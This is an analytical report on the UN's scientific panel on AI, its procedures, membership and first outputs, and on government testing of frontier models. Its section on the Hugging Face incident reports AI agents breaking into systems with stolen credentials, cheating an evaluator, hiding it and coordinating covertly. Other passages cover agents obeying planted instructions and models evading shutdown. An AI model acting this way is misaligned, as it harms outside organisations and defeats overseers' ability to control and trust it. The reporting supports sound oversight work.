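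Global Partners Digital warned in June that the limit could leave out many dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses. Nearly all frontier models are dual-use, since a model that finds software flaws can help to repair a hospital's computers or to attack them. The final wording refers to AI "for military purposes", so it seems to exclude military uses rather than abilities. If so, the panel could report how well models find software flaws but not how an army might exploit those flaws. A government that didn't want the panel to cover cyberattacks could still read the exclusion more broadly, and the resolution doesn't name anyone to settle the dispute.

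Excluding military uses probably helped the resolution pass without a vote, because governments with advanced military AI programmes had less to fear from it. The seismologists in Geneva made a similar bargain when they dropped the comparison of American and Soviet test sites. The resulting gap could be larger for AI, because military uses are among the uses rival governments would most want an agreement to cover, and the panel cannot tell them how common or advanced these are.

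### What the resolution leaves out

The resolution's most important omission is the panel's rules of procedure. It does not settle whether members decide by consensus or by vote, how they choose evidence, who reviews their drafts, or whether they can publish dissents. It requires members to disclose conflicts of interest but contains no rule on recusal, so it is unclear what should happen after a disclosure. It also has no procedure for dismissing or replacing a member.

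A plenary of all member states sets the rules for the climate and biodiversity panels. Negotiators dropped the plenary for the AI panel, so they had to either write the rules into the resolution or leave them to the experts. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on a detailed set of principles and adopted a vague text out of "political expediency". Writing the rules then fell to the panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs. The panel meets mostly online, and few of its members know the UN well.

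Letting the panel's experts write their own rules had an advantage that governments may not have intended. If governments had written the rules by consensus in 2025, they could easily have included a government review of the final draft or a veto over topics, as the biological weapons talks show. The experts can leave such provisions out. But they can also write bad rules, or change rules that become inconvenient in a dispute, and governments have no formal way to stop them. The ozone treaty's technology panel got its detailed guidelines on recusal only after the quarrel over methyl bromide, and the AI panel may likewise not get such guidelines until after a scandal.

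Two other omissions got less attention. The zero draft would have given the first group of experts shorter terms than the advisers, so that the panel would never lose everyone at once. The final resolution has no such provision, and all 40 terms end on 11 February 2029. The resolution also does not mention reappointment. The panel could therefore lose all its experienced members that day, unless the Assembly reappoints some of them.

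The resolution also does not specify how the panel should get data from companies. Pouget and colleagues had suggested that trusted intermediaries, such as the AI safety institutes, collect confidential test results and combine or anonymise them before passing them on. The UN panel may "consult informally with external experts", but companies are not required to give it any information.

### Choosing forty members

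The Secretary-General, António Guterres, opened a public call for candidates in October 2025. More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated, according to his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, so about one in 65 got a seat. Governments had barred UN employees from serving on the panel, but staff at the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the candidates and so helped to decide who joined it. The zero draft had named these three bodies as the panel's secretariat, but governments took them out of the text in June.

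The list that Guterres announced on 4 February 2026 covers 37 countries, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Only China, Germany and the United States have more than one member, with two each. Seven of the countries are in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with three of the 29 countries on the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report. Besides computer scientists, the members include the journalist Maria Ressa and Sonia Livingstone, a British professor who studies children's lives online.

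The limit on nationality does not cap the number of members who work for companies in the United States, the country with most of the leading AI developers. Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the two Americans on the panel, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are a professor and a retired professor. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, so all four must have been listed under other countries. The limit of two members per employer allows this because it applies to each company separately, and there is no limit for the industry as a whole.

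Four out of 40 is a modest share, and a panel with nobody from the industry would know less about current systems. But governments had all agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies, and they wrote very little into the resolution to ensure it. Oweke doubts the panel can stay free of the companies' influence and notes that some of them have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff.

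### The vote of February 2026

The General Assembly had adopted the resolution without a vote, but on 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the panel's members. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Another 72 member states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

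Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the United States, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. She said that her government would not cede authority to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and that it preferred to work with like-minded nations. She also objected to the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel's members.

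Most of this was an argument against UN regulation of AI, but the panel has no power to regulate. It can only summarise research, and its mandate forbids recommendations. The complaint about authoritarian influence is hard to assess from the membership list. China, Russia and Iran had four members in total. The rules bar them from taking instructions from any government, but outsiders cannot check whether they comply.

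The complaint about the selection is stronger, because the resolution required Guterres to publish the criteria and the call for candidates but not the reviewers' assessments. Governments could not find out why one applicant succeeded and another failed. Guterres could easily have answered the objection by publishing a short reason for each choice.

The American position had also hardened. When the Assembly adopted the resolution in August 2025, President Trump had been back in office for seven months. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that, at the same meeting, the United States demanded a vote on an unrelated text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it. It did not try to block the AI resolution, which set the panel's terms, but by February it was objecting to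 the panel.

Ukraine's representative supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about Andrei Neznamov, a specialist in AI regulation whom Russia had nominated. He said that Neznamov had close links to Russian state institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and that this raised concerns about a conflict of interest.

The resolution gave Ukraine no procedure for pursuing this complaint. It requires candidates to disclose their interests but sets no standard for when an interest should disqualify someone. The Assembly also voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not oppose one without opposing or abstaining on the rest. Voting on each name would have allowed governments to object to individuals, but it would also have let them trade votes and punish scientists for their nationality. The single list was probably better for the panel's independence,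 even though it left Ukraine's reasonable question unanswered.

The replies were mild. Speaking for the G77, Uruguay supported the list and regretted that anyone had called a vote on it. Mexico also regretted the vote and praised the list's balance of disciplines and regions. Cyprus, on behalf of the European Union and more than a dozen other countries, called on the members to protect their scientific independence. Ukraine joined the statement despite having abstained. China asked the panel to treat help for developing countries as a core issue, and Iran said that developing countries must be heard. Governments that had just appointed the experts were thus making requests about the content of their work, but the resolution does not require the panel to do more than listen.

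Only Britain's representative addressed the missing rules. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), he said that trust in the panel's independence and rigour would decide whether governments used its reports. He urged the 40 members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish these procedures. He was asking for more openness than his government had required of the International AI Safety Report.

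## The first year of the UN's scientific panel on AI

When the General Assembly appointed the members of the UN's AI panel in February 2026, Britain urged them to agree on rules of procedure and publish them. The members presented findings to governments in Geneva less than five months later, as scheduled, and in September they added a short brief on AI agents that had broken into another company's systems. By early December they did not appear to have published any rules.

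### Three months to write a report

António Guterres opened the first meeting, according to CADE's *UN launches first independent scientific panel on artificial intelligence*. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* says the members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs at this meeting on 3 March. The founding resolution allows up to three vice-chairs, but the panel's membership lists show none. The two co-chairs may therefore have had to write the panel's procedures while also organising a report.

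The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devotes one paragraph of its July report to how it worked. Its members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The resolution lets them form working groups, and the seven chapters of findings suggest that they did. However, the report lists all 40 names together and does not identify who wrote each chapter.

The panel calls the report a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", which suggests that few outsiders reviewed it before publication. The climate panel puts its drafts through two rounds of review, and Bengio's other report goes to companies and civil society groups before it comes out.

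A review would probably have caught some small errors. The panel writes that monthly security fixes for the Firefox browser rose by 1,000% once its developers used advanced AI models, but the figures it gives, from 20–30 a month to 423, amount to an increase of at least 1,300%. According to the executive summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new since 1945, but the chapter on the economy gives roughly 60% since 1940, and only for the United States. These errors do not affect the main findings, and the panel labelled the report preliminary. In announcing the report's launch, the panel promised a first comprehensive report in 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

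### What "broad consensus" means

According to a disclaimer at the front, the report represents "a broad consensus among its members", and "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably meaning "not unanimous"). A member can therefore reject a finding and still be listed as an author. The panel does not define how many members must agree, so a delegate cannot tell whether 25 or 38 of them accept a particular sentence.

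This loose standard has practical advantages. The panel includes a philosopher, a physicist and an expert on children's lives online, and none of them could vouch for every claim about software vulnerabilities. Requiring unanimity within three months would also have given each member a veto. But the ozone treaty's technology panel and the chemical weapons board also work by consensus, and both record minority views, while the July report contains none.

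The panel is much better at showing where studies disagree than where its own members do. It reports that some economists expect AI to raise productivity by less than 1% over ten years, while others expect it to add 5–7% to economic output in the same period. In one scenario, machines take over nearly all work, output rises tenfold and wages fall sharply. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by about 15% relative to others, but Danish data show almost no effect. It is not known whether the panel's 40 members are divided over the risk of losing control of AI, as leading researchers outside the panel are.

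### Where the capability figures come from

The panel may only synthesise existing research, so all its evidence on capabilities comes from others. The benchmark scores that open its findings come from the research group Epoch AI and the company Scale AI. One of these benchmarks, GPQA Diamond, is already close to saturation, a problem the panel describes a page later.

The panel's case that AI progress is speeding up depends mainly on one chart of two measures, adapted from Epoch AI. On Epoch's own index, which combines about 40 benchmarks, the best models gained 8.1 points a year until April 2024 and 15.3 points a year after that. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks models can complete, doubled every 6.6 months until October 2024 and has doubled every 4.6 months since. Task length therefore went from growing about 3.5-fold a year to about 6.1-fold. The panel concludes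 only that progress "has not slowed down and is potentially accelerating".

The evidence on hacking is more dramatic and comes from sources closer to the developers. In a case study of Anthropic's Mythos model, the panel describes a 27-year-old flaw that the model found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. On CyberGym, a test in which agents reproduce known software flaws, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year. The main sources for the case study appear to be an Anthropic announcement and a post by engineers at Mozilla, which makes Firefox. Mozilla does not sell the model, so its figures are a partial check on Anthropic's claims. But Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, so most outsiders could not repeat the work.

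The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI objects to this kind of dependence. It writes that companies largely design the methods for evaluating their own safety and set their own thresholds for withholding a model, with no external verification. Medicines and aircraft undergo standardised independent assessment, but assurance of AI safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". The institutions that could assess AI independently "remain embryonic". Some promising methods, such as reading a model's internal activity to check whether it is being honest, need deeper access than outside evaluators usually get.

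The panel cites the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also leads, for both the point about goodwill and the "evidence dilemma". The dilemma is that governments need evidence before they act, but by the time they have it, acting may be too late. Both points are reasonable, but a delegate who finds them in two international reports may think that two separate groups reached them.

### What the panel could not establish

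The panel lists seven areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effects on productivity and jobs, its harm to the environment, and its effects on individuals and society. It finds that AI is lowering the expertise private groups need to carry out biological and chemical attacks, but that the size of the risk is "poorly understood". It counts more than 40 types of instruments for governing AI and finds little evidence on how well any of them work.

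The panel's list of seven areas omits the abilities of unreleased models and the likelihood that people will lose control of AI agents. The panel offers the list only as examples, and it discusses both subjects elsewhere. But negotiators considering limits on frontier AI would need estimates of these two things most, and it would have been useful for the panel to say plainly that nobody outside the companies can make them.

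The panel also had to interpret its ban on covering military AI. It left out autonomous weapons, along with chemical and biological risks "to the extent that they concern military domain", though it wrote at length about AI hacking. Global Partners Digital had feared that the ban would exclude systems with both civilian and military uses, but the panel has assessed what such systems can do and avoided only their use by armed forces.

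### The Hugging Face incident

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. The agents used stolen or compromised credentials to look for the answers to a test called ExploitGym.

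The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made this the subject of its first thematic brief, published on 21 September. The brief's web page, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, reports that the agents got around network restrictions and communicated across test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems too. No human directed the individual steps. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that nobody had authorised.

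The brief's argument depends on a distinction between error and misalignment, which Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes at length. An ordinary error comes from missing knowledge, a misunderstanding or chance, and a more competent system makes fewer of them. In misalignment, a system's actions work together towards a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions, so greater competence can make things worse by helping the system pursue that goal. The panel classed the incident as misalignment because OpenAI had not asked its agents to cheat on the test or conceal the evidence.

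A sceptic could treat the same events as a case of poor security. OpenAI was testing its agents on hacking, so it is not very surprising that they hacked something. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), even calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the "default interpretation". The concealment is harder to explain this way, because weak security can let an agent out but gives it no reason to hide what it did.

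Bengio's account is compatible with both views. He says that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. Better security would have removed the third condition and probably prevented the break-in. The disagreement is over whether security will still be enough once agents can understand the safeguards and plan around them, and one incident cannot settle that. The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but said this uncertainty is not evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

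### Is a short brief fast enough?

The July report came out while the incident was still unfolding or had only just ended. The panel cited laboratory experiments to show that AI systems can violate safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in also in July, METR published its investigation on 26 August, and the panel released its brief 26 days later.

A brief largely solves the problem of speed for a single event. The panel's brief came about two months after the disclosure. At the doubling times the panel cites, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would grow by 22% to 41% in that time, far less than in the ten months between the panel's first two annual reports.

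The panel can synthesise evidence about an incident only if someone else has already investigated it. It drew on disclosures by the two companies, wider research, and the work of a three-person METR team that included Ajeya Cotra. If OpenAI had disclosed nothing or refused access to outsiders, the panel would have had very little to synthesise. The panel notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every new pattern. It cannot fill that gap itself, because companies are not required to report incidents to it.

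Thematic briefs are quicker to produce than the annual reports, but Oweke writes that they also go through less scientific review. The panel released this one as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post updates at the same address, with the earlier versions listed below, which is a sensible way to handle mistakes. The climate panel's error about Himalayan glaciers stood for more than two years before it came to light.

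A brief on one incident also does not update the general estimates of what AI can do. The panel wrote in July that it would update its report "progressively throughout the year", but the only publications listed on its website are the July report and the September brief. Negotiators who want new figures on capabilities may have to wait until May 2027.

### The donors

The resolution gave the panel no new money, and the panel now depends on donors. The secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for financial and in-kind support, "without whom the Panel would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities". The Omidyar Network is the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar.

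The list of four donors does not include any AI developer, or either of the two countries that are home to nearly all the leading developers. It does not state the amounts given or any conditions attached, or separate cash from help in kind. The resolution requires contributions to be public, and naming the donors may satisfy its wording. But the names alone do not show how much the panel would lose if one of the four withdrew, or whether a donor paid for a particular piece of work.

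Donor governments can have other ties to the panel. Yutaka Matsuo, its Japanese member, chairs the expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*. This is not improper, since the resolution allows officials to serve, but a published declaration of interests would put such ties in context.

### The secretariat that governments did not want

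Oweke writes that governments had been unwilling to place the secretariat in the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and wanted to draw on a wider group of UN agencies that work on AI. In the end, Amandeep Gill, the UN's special envoy for technology, and the digital office coordinate the secretariat, with staff from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. Governments had removed these three bodies from the draft resolution in June 2025.

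The secretariat's role has also grown beyond the logistics governments had in mind. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI now says the role includes "other substantive support as requested by the Panel". Three people from the United Nations University helped to draft and edit the July report. They answer to the panel on content, which gives the scientists some protection, but they must also share their work with the rest of the secretariat, so an office with its own AI policies to promote can read the drafts.

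Several passages in the July report suit the UN, which hosts the panel, though nothing suggests that UN staff changed a finding. The panel calls the UN "the foremost global forum on transboundary risks of this scale". It suggests that a Global Fund on AI, which Guterres had proposed, may help poorer countries, and it describes a UN platform for talks with AI developers as "one promising option". The members may well believe all this, but they did not need to write it, because their mandate forbids recommendations. A delegate who already distrusts the secretariat will notice that they favour UN proposals. The panel was more careful in its September brief, which reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options without recommending any.

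Gill's comments in the July announcement could also mislead. He said the realities in the report were now "independently verified", but the panel had collected and weighed published studies, many of which nobody has verified.

### Company employees on the panel

The four members whom Oweke counts as employees of large American technology companies have varied jobs.

| Member | Country | Position |
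|---|---|---|
| Joëlle Barral | France | Leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind |
| Maximilian Nickel | Germany | Research director at Meta |
| Silvio Savarese | Italy | Chief scientist at Salesforce, and a professor at Stanford |
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Ethiopia | Leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya |

No member lists OpenAI or Anthropic as an employer, although the panel has written more about their models than about anyone else's. This avoids one conflict of interest but creates others. When the panel assessed a serious failure at OpenAI in September, some of its members worked for OpenAI's competitors and another worked for Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest investors. Google and Meta could gain from harsh criticism of a rival, but also from mild criticism, because their own agents may behave in the same way. Neither the press release nor the panel's page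 on the brief mentions whether any of these members withdrew from the discussion.

The July report's page on open-source AI raises a similar question. It mentions Meta's "powerful" Llama models, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and the Russian bank Sberbank's GigaChat. The panel includes employees of Meta and Google; Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud business; and Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank about whom Ukraine had expressed reservations in February. Any history of open models would include Llama and Qwen, but GigaChat is a less obvious choice. There is no evidence that these members influenced the passage, but outsiders cannot check because the panel has not published the names of chapter authors or any declarations of interest.

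### The critique from Umeå

A week after the report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the panel had not yet earned the trust it was asking for. They stressed that they had no evidence of capture and did not doubt the members' integrity, but objected that readers had no way to confirm it. They pointed to the European Medicines Agency, which publishes its experts' disclosure forms in a searchable database. The climate panel keeps its forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

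They made five proposals. They thought the panel could carry out the first three by itself, but that the last two depended on member states and the UN.

| Proposal | What the panel and the UN have made public |
|---|---|
| Publish a method for weighing evidence, choosing priorities and settling disagreements | A paragraph on the number of meetings |
| Publish meeting summaries, evidence submissions and responses to outside experts | Apparently nothing |
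| Present competing views, with standard terms for confidence | Disagreements between studies, but not between members |
| Publish declarations of interest and the size of donations, and set up a committee with recusal rules | Employers, donors' names, and a statement that members must disclose their interests |
| Pool the funding and separate the scientists from the secretariat | A statement that the secretariat does not direct the science |

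The UN has mostly answered the critique by restating the rules. The panel's FAQ, which predates it, says members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests. The July report adds that they have the legal status of UN "experts on mission", and that each has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. In September the panel repeated, in almost the same words as the FAQ, that its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval".

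One criticism from Tucker and colleagues was that it was unclear whether governments could filter the panel's text as they do the climate panel's summaries. They cannot, because the resolution gives them no such power. The UN's statements do not cover recusal, the size of donations or the handling of dissent, so the critique still stands on these points.

Some of the other criticisms are weaker. Tucker and colleagues quote the disclaimer as "no member endorses every point", which would mean that all 40 members disagree with something. The actual wording only allows members to disagree. Tucker and colleagues also argue that the report concentrates on frontier AI and catastrophic risk, reflecting the interests of prominent members, and covers existing harms and inequality in much less depth. But five of the report's eight main findings are about unequal access to AI, the conditions that make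 it useful, disinformation, and human rights. Bengio's comments at the launch were about catastrophic harm, which may have influenced how people read the report.

The panel's later conduct strengthens this complaint. In July it named possible subjects for its briefs, including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. Its first brief was instead about loss of control, the subject most closely associated with Bengio. The choice is easy to defend because an AI company's agents had just broken into another company, but the panel could have avoided suspicion by publishing how it chose the subject.

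Tucker and colleagues are also right that the panel warns against evidence from developers and then uses a lot of it. They call METR's estimates of task length "developer-adjacent", which is a little harsh, since METR takes no money from the major AI companies. The panel could have answered most of the objection by briefly explaining how it weighed such sources.

Dignum, one of the critics, had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, the website that published the article, has received grants from the Omidyar Network. Notes at the end of the article disclose both connections. People outside the UN cannot learn as much about the financial interests of the panel's members.

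### How governments used the findings

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its report on a Wednesday, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva the following Monday. The panel offers the executive summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French. A small delegation would have struggled to study nearly 60 pages before the Dialogue opened. However, more than 30 panel members were due to attend, and delegates can learn a lot by questioning them.

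Delegates in Geneva were not negotiating a treaty, so they had little to decide. The panel described the report's role there as a "common scientific starting point for discussion", a modest aim that makes any effect on policy hard to trace.

The meeting could have more influence on the panel. In the July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI promises to take the Dialogue's outcomes into account and says it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States", though the resolution does not oblige it to accept them. The developing countries failed to get a plenary in 2025, but the scientists themselves have now invited some input from governments. This could make the panel's reports more relevant to governments, but it could also let a well-organised bloc fill the panel's agenda, since the panel has no published rule for declining requests.

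The timing was better in September, when the panel released its brief the day before the General Assembly's general debate began. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was due to brief the Security Council that week on AI security and safeguards, according to Hindustan Times, so Council members could read an independent account of what had gone wrong at OpenAI before hearing from him. This is probably the most practical help the panel has given governments so far, especially those with no AI testers of their own.

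Many people will have learned about the brief from news reports, some of which were less cautious than the brief itself. The panel had suggested that AI safety "may be becoming a matter of collective security". Hindustan Times turned this into a statement that safety must no longer be just a matter for companies, and reported that the UN had called for a comprehensive review of the technology. A UN News report, republished by Global Issues as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), opened with the panel calling for changes to safeguards. The panel's press release had encouraged this reading by quoting one member, Qinghua Lu, as saying "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones", which sounds much more like a recommendation than anything in the panel's summary of the brief.

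Any influence on the debate that week would be hard to separate from other events that may have led governments to take AI risks more seriously in September. A few days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower AI development, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had quickly supported him. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed the idea.

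### Did the American position change?

The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February, and there is little sign that its attitude has changed. It is not among the donors. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke to reporters on the sidelines of the General Assembly in September, and the comments Hindustan Times quotes were about liability. He said the government would not relieve AI companies of responsibility for damage their systems cause. A government that relies on liability has less need of an international assessment, because its own courts can weigh the evidence.

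American opposition has done less visible damage to the UN panel than to the International AI Safety Report, which lost its American nominee. No government can recall a member of the panel, and both of its American members helped write the July report.

While the UN panel was still writing its first report, the US government acted alone on frontier models. Tucker and colleagues recount that in June 2026 the Department of Commerce used export controls to make Anthropic disable two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. It reversed the decision after 18 days. The panel had published nothing that governments of other affected countries could use to judge whether the order was justified.

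## Government testing of AI models and the EU's expert panel

The US Department of Commerce, which made Anthropic disable two models in June 2026, also tests AI models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. Several other governments have similar institutes, and some run tests together. The European Union belongs to their network, and since June 2026 it has also had a panel of 60 outside experts who can ask the European Commission to demand information from an AI company. The institutes and the EU panel give experts more direct access to information about the models than the UN's AI panel has, since the UN panel can only review existing research. But they also tie the experts to governments that compete or negotiate over AI.

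### Ten members and three joint exercises

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) lists the network's ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is the most important non-member. India, Russia and all Latin American countries are also outside the network.

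The members dropped the word "safety" from the network's name at a meeting in San Diego in late 2025. The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had removed the same word from the American institute's name a few months earlier, when he turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI. A narrow focus on measurement may still help the network last, as it helped the seismologists in Geneva.

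In the first joint exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They used three public benchmarks, which covered school mathematics problems, reading comprehension, and general knowledge in many languages. The network reports that technical staff met every week and recorded each choice they made, such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers and how long the answers could be. They also ran the tests on two software platforms. None of the benchmarks was hard for a leading model, but the exercise was mainly a way to compare methods.

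The second exercise, in early 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third, that summer, covered AI agents, and its subjects included leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (the same network's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The published lists of participants for these two exercises include Kenya and South Korea but not the United States.

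CAISI's later reports illustrate how much a score can depend on the tester. CAISI tends to get lower scores than other evaluators on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of real software repairs, probably because it gives models different instructions, tools and budgets. When it tested GLM-5.2, a model by the Chinese company Z.ai, the mathematics scores were 5–10% lower unless it used a one-paragraph prompt that Z.ai had recommended. The leading models' scores on the same tests differed by less than that, so the choice of prompt could have changed their ranking.

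### How CAISI tests Chinese models

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier models from China. The first report, in September 2025, compared three models by the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents running on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. The same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models.

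Lutnick presented the evaluation as a test of American AI against "adversary AI" and declared that "American AI dominates", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI also counted how often the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. To accept that result, a third country would have to accept the US government's judgement of which narratives are misleading.

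CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, from 2026, contain no such test and no statements by politicians. For the first of them, CAISI (2026) used a statistical method from educational testing that treats models like students taking an exam. Each model has an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI's analysts estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit which models solved which tasks. They then rescale ability so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, so a lead of *D* points multiplies them by 10^(D/400). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, and this 460-point lead multiplies the odds by about 14. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

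By this measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own results, it had matched American models that were only two months old.

| Benchmark | Public? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated) |
| PortBench (translating software into another language) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
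| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | No | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | Yes | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | Yes | 100% | 92% | 97% |

### Objections to the eight-month gap

*Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (2026), a Russian-language article on takoekino.pro, reports critics' claims that nobody can reproduce CAISI's result because two of the nine benchmarks are closed, and that the gap is widest on those two. But the article's example is the hacking test, which CAISI describes as public. The gap on that test is 39 points, wider than on either closed benchmark, though CAISI had to estimate DeepSeek's score from a sample of the tasks.

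DeepSeek V4 Pro looks much weaker on the closed benchmarks than on most of the public ones. One possible reason is that CAISI chose tests that suited American models, though CAISI says it committed to the whole set before it saw any results. Another possible reason is that models may have seen some of the public questions in training. The public scores are also weak evidence that DeepSeek has caught up, because GPQA Diamond and the mathematics tests are too close to saturated to show much of a gap. Even GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap American model, gets at least 87% on them.

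CAISI's weighting is easier to criticise. It gives its five subjects equal weight, though abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek is far behind, has only one of the nine benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Pro beats Claude Opus 4.6 on the mathematics and FrontierScience tests. The single figure of eight months does not show this, and other equally reasonable weights would produce a different figure.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". It interprets CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap and contrasts it with an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, in which the gap has stayed about the same. The two charts may conflict less than they seem to, because if progress speeds up while China stays eight months behind, the gap in points still grows.

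Some of CAISI's findings have been favorable to Chinese models. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs. In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of the publicly available attacks could hijack an agent running on that model. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months older.

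Those delays are consistent with a separate estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute. It put the leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Britain is a close ally of the United States, but its institute had no obvious reason to make American companies look less dominant than CAISI did in May.

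### Two governments test Kimi K3

In late July 2026, CAISI and the British institute jointly tested Kimi K3, a new model by the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes two tests. ExploitBench, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser and scores how far the model gets towards a working attack. The other simulates a company network with about 20 machines. Breaking in takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

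| | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws that gave the model full control of the target | 20 of 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Average steps completed in the simulated network | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, so it can carry out the attack, but not reliably. The simulated network had no defenders. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with either kind of attack.

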